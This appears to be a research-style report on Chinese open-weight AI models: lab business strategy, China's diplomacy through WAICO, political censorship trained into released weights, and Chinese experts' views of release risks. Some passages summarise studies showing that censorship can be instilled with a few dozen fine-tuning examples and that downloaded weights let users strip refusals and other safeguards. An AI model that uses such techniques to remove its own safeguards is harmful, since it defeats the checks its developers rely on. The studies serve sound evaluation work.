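Liang had said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise money, but DeepSeek was now taking 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from investors, including Tencent and a state AI fund, with Liang supplying 40% himself. In the transcript published by Momentum Works, he says the company may one day have to rely on business customers for its income. He thought API sales alone could support a listed company if research stalled. He also doubted that any model developer would make very large profits, because too many companies were competing and the differences between them were small. If he is right, DeepSeek gives up less profit by publishing its weights, but it also has less money to train its next model.

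Liang has moved closer to Li on this last point. In December 2023, Li called the large number of Chinese models a waste of resources, according to Sun (2024). Liang told investors much the same and predicted that only three or four serious competitors would remain.

Yan has also promised that MiniMax will stay open until someone achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chinese labs usually take to mean AI capable enough to do human work. That limit is slightly at odds with his statement that AGI should belong to everyone. In an interview reported in November 2026, he said he would make a profit by reducing the cost of running models, without raising prices. He has some evidence that outsiders add value. Within two weeks of MiniMax releasing H3, developers had built about 300 models on it, including one from the American company fal.ai that makes a five-second video in three seconds,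 according to TMTPost's *下跌周期中的MinMax*.

Rising costs could still push the startups towards closed models. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* in July 2026 that larger models require more revenue, which makes closed release more tempting. Wang Tiezhen, who helped Chinese labs launch their models while he worked at Hugging Face, asked in the autumn whether open models were going through their darkest hour, according to 凤凰网. He said that so many new models were appearing that each got less attention, and that most developers could no longer afford to run the largest ones. He also said that closed providers were using their lower costs to compete for the cheaper work where open models had done well. Li had made a similar argument about costs two years earlier. Wang now works for a company that helps people run open models, so he has no obvious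 reason to exaggerate their problems.

### Where safety comes in

Almost none of this debate was about whether a released model might be dangerous. Li's reported objections in 2024 concerned quality, cost and revenue. ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to Liang's interview that DeepSeek's mission statement didn't mention safety. It later noted, in its analysis of the investor meeting, that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that Chinese labs generally treat safety as complying with the rules. Few of the labs prioritized the risk of losing control of an AI system.

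Executives' statements to staff and investors do not fully describe what their companies do. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model.

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, is the clearest exception. In an internal memo that Bloomberg reported in July 2026, he argued that the most advanced AI should remain open to everyone. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) summarizes his view as being that safety comes from "broad participation, sharing, and oversight" rather than from technological barriers. Outsiders who can examine a model may well find faults that its developer missed, but their scrutiny doesn't stop someone else from using the same weights to cause harm. Tang also had a commercial reason for his argument, since Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's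 best open models.

Wang drew the opposite lesson from the risks. He thought safety concerns were making labs hesitate to publish, a view 凤凰网 summarises with the idiom 投鼠忌器 (wanting to throw something at a rat but fearing to break the dishes beside it). But his main advice to labs was to work out quickly how to make money.

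## What part does open-source AI play in China's diplomacy toward the Global South?

China's government presents open-source AI to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, as evidence that it will share a technology that a few companies control. It makes this offer in two official plans and in the treaty of a new international organisation, which had 38 founding members by November 2026. None of these texts requires anyone to release a model. Developers can download a model without their government joining the organisation, as teams in Uganda and Singapore did. Chinese diplomacy mainly adds training, business contacts and a forum for agreeing technical standards. These, along with cloud services and hardware, could give China more lasting influence than the models do.

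### From a UN resolution to two action plans

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution proposed by China, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. The resolution had American support and more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. It is a recommendation, so no government has to act on it.

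The resolution also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which suits China because it faces American technology restrictions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, welcomed the American role but strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

China made a more specific offer that September, at a UN meeting it hosted with Zambia, where Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a capacity-building plan with ten actions. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang says China "is ready to" help build AI infrastructure, cooperate on developing models, and responsibly create open-source and inclusive AI communities. The offer was unilateral, and other countries had no way to enforce it. According to NetEase, the ministry said China would hold ten AI seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025,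 a promise that was at least easy to check.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, published at the Shanghai AI conference on 26 July 2025, describes AI as an "international public good". It calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documents and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources. The plan doesn't say who decides what is sensitive, so the term is wide open to interpretation. Because the plan isn't a treaty, a government could later restrict a model without breaking any legal commitment under it.

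### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day it published the 2025 plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Vietnam, Iran, Togo and others signed two weeks later.

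*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, names 37 of WAICO's 38 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Egypt or any major Western democracy.

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the treaty article by article. WAICO is limited to civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, coordinating technical standards and governance rules, and encouraging "joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem". A member could satisfy the last of these by sharing some code or paying for a workshop, and the provision doesn't require Moonshot or DeepSeek to publish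 its next model.

A Council of all the members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. Each member has one vote. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members and tries to reach consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of those voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, at least 26 have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China has no veto, and the African and Latin American members on SESEC's list could supply all 18 votes between them.

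Although WAICO's members are formally equal, China may have more influence than the others. It proposed and hosts the organisation, and has more AI companies and engineers to offer than most other members. The Council can also accept money from companies and individuals, so Chinese firms could pay for programmes if the members agree. Countries that rely on those programmes may hesitate to vote against China.

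WAICO was still being set up in November 2026. Its treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said three days later that China was the first country to do so, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He said China would push to get the organisation running and focus it on practical cooperation with the Global South. Magliveras worries that the low threshold could let WAICO start with very few members. With only three members, two could hold a meeting and take decisions.

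Membership may bring one practical advantage, since China has promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among members. But a country doesn't need to be a member to use a model that is already public.

### What a government with few chips can do

Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant that answers questions in a language the major AI companies have neglected. Building a model from scratch would be far too expensive, but an open model gives the ministry's engineers most of what they need. They collect text in the local language and continue training the model on it, then train it on examples of good questions and answers. Finally, native speakers test the model.

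By a rough calculation, adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so adapting a model with 32 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of its peak speed, could do that in about 17 hours. Training a model that size on about 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, would take the same server nearly 70 years.

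Getting enough text is often the hard part, because some languages have little writing online. The engineers may need to pay people to translate, transcribe speech or write examples. Models also tend to split words from less common languages into more tokens, so each answer takes more computing than the same answer in English. The ministry also needs machines to run the assistant every day.

Chinese suppliers can help with these other needs, but the customer's position differs a good deal between them.

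| What the government gets | What it still needs | What the supplier could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Chips, electricity and engineers | Future versions |
| Cloud service | A reliable connection and money for the bills | The whole service |
| AI servers | Electricity, maintenance and compatible software | Spare parts, updates and new chips |
| Training | Jobs for the people trained | Future places |

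A government can reduce its dependence on suppliers by running an open model on machines it already owns. If it buys a complete package from one supplier, free weights matter much less, because it may have to rewrite software or replace servers to switch suppliers.

The training China has promised is useful but small compared with the need. Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to Graylin and colleagues. If WAICO's 37 members besides China shared the places equally, each would get about 27 a year. A small country could staff a good technical team with that many people, but could not run AI services across its government.

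China's planning agency has published ten examples of AI cooperation abroad in its third annual collection, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The agency is promoting its own country's work and has little reason to include failures, so the collection can't show how often such projects succeed.

### Uganda, Singapore and Malaysia

In October 2025 a small team at Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, Uganda, published two Sunflower models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, both based on Alibaba's free Qwen3 models. Sunbird reported that they understood most of Uganda's languages better than any other model available. It released them openly, so clinics and schools can use them too. Because Qwen3 has an Apache licence, Sunbird didn't need permission from Alibaba or an agreement between governments.

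Singapore has far more money and computing power than Uganda, but its national AI programme, AI Singapore, also builds models for the languages of poorer neighbours. In November 2025 it released a version of its Sea-Lion model based on Qwen3, which it trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That training would take about ten weeks on the server in the calculation above. AI Singapore had built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

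That change of base model is mixed evidence that free models create dependence. Alibaba won a prominent project that had relied on American models. But AI Singapore could switch because it had kept its own regional data and knew how to use it, and it can switch again if a better base model appears elsewhere.

Both teams built working models that others can download. This is good evidence that open weights make local-language AI cheaper to build, but it doesn't show whether public services improved. It also isn't evidence that sharing models wins diplomatic support, since neither Uganda nor Singapore is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

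Malaysia, a founding member, had a much more awkward experience with Chinese hardware. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026 and that DeepSeek would make a model available. Bloomberg reported that her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

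American pressure probably contributed to Malaysia's retreat. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could breach its export rules, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly cited Teo's announcement as proof that China was exporting a complete AI system. Malaysia's growing data-centre industry also relied on American chips. Whatever the exact reason for the retreat, the choice of hardware was political as well as technical. Malaysian developers could still download DeepSeek's models without a shipment or a ministerial announcement.

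### Wider access or a new dependence?

Many governments want what China is offering. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups put safety first, while governments put capacity-building first. A health minister in a country with too few doctors may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about the risks of an advanced model.

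Leaders in some receiving countries have welcomed WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Pakistani columnist Hasan Muhammad, in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026), saw it as a move away from unilateral control towards something more representative. Chinese state media published both views, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. But most countries have no leading AI company of their own, so it is easy to understand why they would want a say in the rules.

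The RCC, the regional communications body for the post-Soviet states, took a more practical interest in WAICO. Its notice, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), lists the organisation's three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open source. Six RCC members had signed the WAICO agreement.

Standards could bring China commercial benefits that open weights alone do not. If WAICO members agreed on technical requirements that Chinese products already met, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage whenever a government bought an AI system. Members might still choose sensible standards that other companies could meet. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards, and the outcome will depend on what the Council does.

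Anna Sytnik (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, raises a similar doubt from inside a member country. Sytnik, who belongs to a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, points out that most states discuss the rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. She asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or extend China's influence. It may well do some of each, because a country can gain useful skills from a programme and feel indebted to whoever paid for it.

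In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to push the Global South onto China's "AI stack", meaning its models and the chips, cloud services and software beneath them. She thought the offer was more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to build technology organisations, but wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she believed it was gaining traction. Nine more countries had joined by November. SESEC names eight of them, including Vietnam and Tanzania, but none of the eight is a large AI power, so they only partly answer her doubt.

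It is hard to tell how much of this support China owes to open models. Belarus, Cuba, Pakistan and Russia had close ties with China long before DeepSeek released R1, and would probably have joined a Chinese-led organisation anyway. Brazil and Kenya are more interesting cases, but signing doesn't commit them to use Chinese AI or support China on other questions.

Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model with its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to rely less on Chinese data and models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

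The American chip rule of November 2026 restricts chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all founding members of WAICO. This could make Chinese hardware more appealing to them, provided Huawei can make enough chips to export.

Some critics see WAICO as a way for China to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees anything binding. Graylin and colleagues agree with them about China's intent but think WAICO's agenda closely matches the UN's plans. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing, and more than 20 countries have nominated training centres for a UN-supported network. If that money arrives, a government could train its engineers through the UN, adapt a Chinese open model and run it on machines from a third country. Without it, a poor government may have to take whichever complete package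 it can afford.

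## What happens to political censorship once the weights are released?

Chinese developers train their chatbots' models to avoid certain political answers, and the companies that host the models filter and monitor what users do. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model independently avoids the filters and monitoring but not the effects of the training, which vary a great deal between models. Chinese rules concentrate on services for the public and barely apply to a developer that only publishes weights. Beijing probably tolerates this gap because it still controls the platforms that a dissident would need to reach a large audience.

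### Training and filtering

If someone in Shanghai asks a hosted chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the service's filters can block the question or the answer, and the company can suspend the user's account. Even if the question gets through, the model may refuse to answer because its developer trained it to.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that Chinese services, when tested by hand, censored single answers, whole conversations and accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation.

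Any censorship in a downloaded model comes from its training. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined this censorship in DeepSeek's R1. On sensitive Chinese topics, the model skipped its usual written reasoning. In about 97% of the censored cases it gave a ready-made answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused to answer. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been Chinese since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

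Developers can add censorship with little training data. The same researchers mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in maths and science hardly changed. The method is not very precise, because the model also began to censor some other Chinese topics.

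### What the rules require

The Chinese central government's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model by retraining or similar steps, and report the content to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government.

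The Measures treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model writes. This was new in Chinese AI regulation, according to *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025). A social media company is usually liable for a user's post only if it knew or should have known about the problem, but an AI company is directly responsible for its chatbot's output.

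More detailed requirements are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that helped to draft it. Its main political requirements are:

- **Training data.** A provider must reject a source if more than 5% of the content it samples is illegal or "unhealthy".
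- **Answers.** At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse questions that plainly seek banned content, and answer all others.
- **Users.** The provider must check what people type and set rules for suspending those who repeatedly enter banned material.

For testing, the standard recommends at least 10,000 keywords and at least 2,000 questions. It also recommends 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the second set includes some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore has a reason to train its model to give approved answers, because a model that refused every awkward question would fail the test.

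The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a provider can't meet it by putting a strict filter around an uncensored model. This helps explain why political limits remain in the downloaded weights, since a lab that publishes a model usually wants to offer it as a service in China too.

China Policy describes national standards like this one as voluntary, but this one supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approval. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Staff at the internet regulator, the CAC, reportedly also test models themselves. Even so, CSET's translators think it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

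### What if a developer only publishes weights?

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering such a service. Neither the Measures nor the standard has a separate rule for publishing weights. On the most natural reading, a lab that only put a model on Hugging Face would not be a provider. The Measures require an assessment only for certain public services, although Pan and Xu describe them as requiring approval for every Chinese model before release.

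It is not completely clear which developers the rules cover. Zou and Zhang report criticism that the definition of a provider is broad enough to include services that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. But the government narrowed the rules after consulting companies and experts. The first draft had reached beyond public services and given providers three months to retrain a model after discovering unlawful content. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* says this deadline would have been especially hard on open-source developers and could have led to fewer open models.

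Responsibility for political censorship passes to whoever turns the weights into a public service. A Chinese start-up that builds a chatbot on Kimi K3 has to add filters, monitor users and complete any required assessment, but a hospital that runs the same model only for its staff does not have to. In an infringement case, a Chinese court has also held that a company had a duty of care over its AI's output. Just Security reads the decision as a sign that companies which modify open models and sell the result will face more liability than a neutral supplier of technology.

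According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, an earlier technical document barred services offered to the public from using another company's foundation model unless that model was registered. The main requirements of the 2025 standard don't repeat this ban. While it applied, a lab that wanted Chinese companies to build on its model had a good reason to register it, even if publishing the weights didn't require registration.

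The standard covers models that a provider installs on a customer's phone or computer. The provider must activate the service through official channels, check answers on the device against a keyword list and keep logs that the device can upload when it goes online. These controls are absent when a person downloads a model and runs it with ordinary software.

### How much do Chinese models censor?

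Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
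| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Not given |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

In one inaccurate answer, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Such mistakes can also come from gaps in a model's knowledge, so the inaccuracy figures are weaker evidence of censorship than the refusals.

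The Chinese models refused less often in English, but language made much less difference than whether a model was Chinese or American. The gap between the two countries' models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. Chinese training text or weaker technology is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This may mean the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the result.

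Most users will rarely see these refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models on a broad range of social topics from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused 3.9% of the time. DeepSeek's refusals were mostly about sensitive Chinese subjects, such as the persecution of intellectuals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about political figures from other countries.

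More recently, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of mentioning China. The researchers asked versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, in English, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in China to official channels.

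The models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion. They refused 66% of requests to organise against the government and 42% of requests to criticise it. They also refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government and 24% of requests to express support for it. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models' developers seem to block more than those censors did, perhaps because regulators are more likely to punish a company for allowing too much than for blocking too much.

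American models showed weaker versions of both patterns. They refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so some of the Chinese models' caution may not come from Chinese regulation. Political slant can also enter through training text. Fortune describes a Nature paper on Chinese state media in a dataset that developers use to train language models, and says the effects may reach models built outside China.

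The four Chinese models avoided the request without refusing it in 23% of their answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. They sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help, which a count of refusals alone would miss.

### The same models outside the hosted service

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pan and Xu can tell how much of this behaviour comes from the weights, because they tested the models through APIs. Naseh and colleagues give better evidence. They wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every answer on 66 of the subjects. Political censorship had previously appeared mainly in online chatbots, but R1 censored its answers even when people ran the weights privately. Alibaba's QwQ-32B showed only mild censorship on a local machine and much stricter censorship when hosted, so for some models most of the censorship comes from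 the service's filters.

The smaller models that DeepSeek trained using R1 kept almost none of its political censorship. Naseh and colleagues gave six of them about 10,000 questions that R1 had censored, and each model censored 0.3% or less. DeepSeek had trained them on about 800,000 examples, of which probably very few were political. The six models include the versions with 32 billion and 70 billion weights that many Chinese hospitals run.

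The US government has also tested Chinese models on political questions. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US standards agency NIST in September 2025, found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. TechRepublic adds that the pattern appeared in weights run locally, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain it.

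NIST published these results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so it wasn't a disinterested judge. But its findings on language fit the independent studies reasonably well. Three months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. (NIST had expanded its set of questions, so these percentages aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.) R1's censorship seems to have carried over more to other languages. Naseh and colleagues found that, of the questions R1 always censored in English, it censored 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

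Other developers have altered released Chinese models to remove their political limits, but removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove a slant. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, tested Chinese models from ten companies, along with models that others had built on them, and found official framing in every company's products. Several chatbots, for example, dismissed well-documented human rights abuses in Xinjiang as false. The framing persisted in supposedly uncensored versions of DeepSeek. The study, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, relied on close reading of answers, so it can't show how often the framing occurs.

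A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model may therefore unknowingly pass some of the model's political limits on to customers. Abroad, an open release may spread official views that the Chinese government would otherwise struggle to convey, though the low scores in Spanish and Arabic suggest this effect varies a lot by language.

### Why would Beijing accept the loss?

Releasing the weights weakens the state's control within China. Someone with a suitable computer can ask a downloaded model about forbidden subjects without leaving a record at a Chinese company. The government could stop Chinese labs from publishing weights but had not done so by August 2026, when Webster considered whether fear of dissent might lead it to.

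He thought this was unlikely. Getting online in China and using the platforms that reach large numbers of people involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to mobilise the public with AI. He added that models have some political discipline in their weights and that the best ones need very expensive hardware. If discontent grew strong enough to overwhelm the state's ability to repress it, he argued, the party would be in danger with or without AI. (He took cyberattacks and biological misuse more seriously as possible triggers.)

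Webster based this on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts and on the continued releases. He offered it as a hypothesis about what officials think, and no official statement confirms it.

The cost of hardware is the weakest part of his argument. Kimi K3 needs a large server, but Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. That is less than a hundredth of K3's size. A model like this can draft leaflets, translate foreign news and explain how other protest movements organised. People can also rent the hardware for larger models, as NIST did when it ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips in the cloud. Renting inside China would probably leave a record of the customer, but a Chinese exile in Europe could rent it freely.

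Beijing also cannot count on the censorship trained into the weights. R1 has a lot of it, but the small models made from R1, which people can most easily run at home, have very little. As small models improve, private users will be able to run a capable model for less money and with fewer political limits. Someone who wants an uncensored answer can also choose a model altered to remove the censorship.

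Identity checks and surveillance are a much stronger obstacle. Cheaper hardware makes it easier to write a thousand different posts, but someone still has to publish them, and the police can trace each account to a person. A local model might help people reword posts to get past keyword filters, but it can't make their accounts anonymous. People could pass messages on by hand or from device to device, but this is slower and never required AI. Webster's conclusion therefore stands despite the flaw in part of his reasoning.

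The state loses more control over what people read in private. A student who runs a model at home may learn about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown without organising anything. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censorship works partly by making information inconvenient to find, which deters most people but not determined ones. Downloading a model takes some skill and effort, so for now it probably attracts mainly people who were already looking for censored information. That could change if local models became as easy to install as a phone app. The standard's rules for on-device models would give regulators some control over apps from Chinese companies, but not over software that people install themselves.

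If Beijing banned Chinese labs from publishing weights, it would lose the benefits of open release without closing this gap, because people in China could still use open American models. In Pan and Xu's tests, two versions of Meta's Llama 2, which has been downloadable since 2023, refused less than 3% of the sensitive questions in Chinese. The Interim Measures let the authorities block foreign AI services that break Chinese rules, but blocking a service doesn't affect a model already on someone's computer.

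## How do Chinese experts weigh the dangers of release against its benefits?

Chinese developers who favour open models generally admit that nobody can undo a release and that outsiders can get around a model's safeguards, but they think the benefits are greater. Some scholars add that open release creates little danger that didn't already exist. This argument works well for a model no stronger than those people can already download, but it is much weaker for the world's strongest open model, which in late 2026 was Chinese. Several legal scholars want rules that tighten as models become more capable. The best-known scheme, from a roundtable in May 2026, is one professor's proposal, not government policy.

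### What supporters hope to gain

On 3 November 2026, developers from Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax discussed open models at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. All three companies publish weights, and openness was the conference's theme, so the speakers were unlikely to call for a ban. Their admissions about the risks are therefore better evidence than their praise for open source.

Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said the company publishes its models so that AGI will arrive sooner. China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026) reported that if AGI were a year away, he would want it tomorrow. Zhejiang Online's *数智新侠影* (2026) reported his suggestion that AGI might bring a cure for some type of cancer, so a year's delay could lead to deaths. This is a serious argument if AGI turns out as he hopes, but faster progress also leaves less time to learn how to control the technology.

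Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, argued that openness can make AI safer because more researchers can examine it. Researchers who have the weights can attack a model in their own laboratory and study what happens inside it, while with a hosted service they see only its answers. But when they find a fault, copies already downloaded still contain it, so much of the benefit goes to the next model.

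Weights are also harder to check than software, as Robin Li of Baidu argued in 2024. In *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026), the law professor Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei contrast the fixed logic of code with the probabilities encoded in a model's weights, and conclude that open weights fall short of the older idea of open source.

Liu also expects open models to help defenders. In the summer of 2026, defenders turned to GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help them, which supports his view. But attackers receive an open model on the same day as defenders, and attackers need to find only one unrepaired weakness. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that it announced in April 2026. Webster recounts that Anthropic first gave access only to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences, and later released a less capable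 version to the public. A Chinese lab could do something similar by offering defenders a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. The eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights would probably have been too short for a large organisation to find and repair many faults.

Liu made a broader argument about power, saying that open source takes core technology out of the hands of a few companies and lets people everywhere help create AI. They can then work on problems that the largest companies neglect, such as support for less common languages. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had made a similar case in his July memo.

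An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people don't have enough computing power to threaten China's national security with them. The United States does, but it already has stronger models. This is hard to reconcile with the previous argument. If only governments and large companies can run K3, publishing it does not put advanced AI in everyone's hands. But if a small company can rent enough hardware to use it, a criminal group probably can too.

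Zhang also hopes that open models will increase China's influence. Zhang argues that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. That would move some power from American companies to China rather than spread it widely.

### What the developers admit

Liu named two dangers of open models that closed models do not share. A lab cannot fix copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with the weights can look for ways around the post-training on which the model's safety largely depends.

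Gao replied that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because people can misuse a hosted model and the model itself may cause harm. But he also accepted that open source could make safety problems larger, according to Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026). He said DeepSeek was studying how to limit some of its open models' abilities.

Gu Lingyun of Peking University warns that after people have altered a model and passed it on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where it has gone. A hospital may have a copy with its safeguards intact while a criminal group has one without them, and the authorities may not know about the second copy.

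Some Chinese scholars conclude that labs should not publish certain models. Huang Li, whose research has support from a major national social science fund, proposes a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. According to Cheung and Wang, the list would include models that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, and models that could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems.

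The second category is very wide. Any good coding model can find some security flaws, and programmers want this ability so they can fix the flaws. Read literally, the rule could stop Chinese labs from publishing most of their best models. A workable version would need a threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help.

There are alternatives to a ban, even for biological weapons. Webster points out that developers can leave dangerous information out of the training data or train a model to refuse certain requests. Leaving information out is more promising for an open model, because a user who has the weights can train refusals away but has to find missing knowledge somewhere else. This method still has limits: when Moonshot left hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training, the model's hacking ability fell only modestly.

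### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Suppose a lab publishes a model, a second company fine-tunes it, and a third uses the result to build a medical assistant. A hospital installs the assistant, which recommends a dangerous dose. The fault could have come from the original weights, the fine-tuning, the assistant's software or the way the hospital used it. With a closed model, the developer would at least have records of the requests and control which version was in use.

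John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association and is not Chinese, raised this problem at Wuzhen. He said a friend who chairs a bank was worried about using open models because the bank couldn't tell where their data came from or what faults they might have. Air travel and car repair have had many years to develop rules about responsibility and insurance. Open-source projects have many contributors, so it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a failure.

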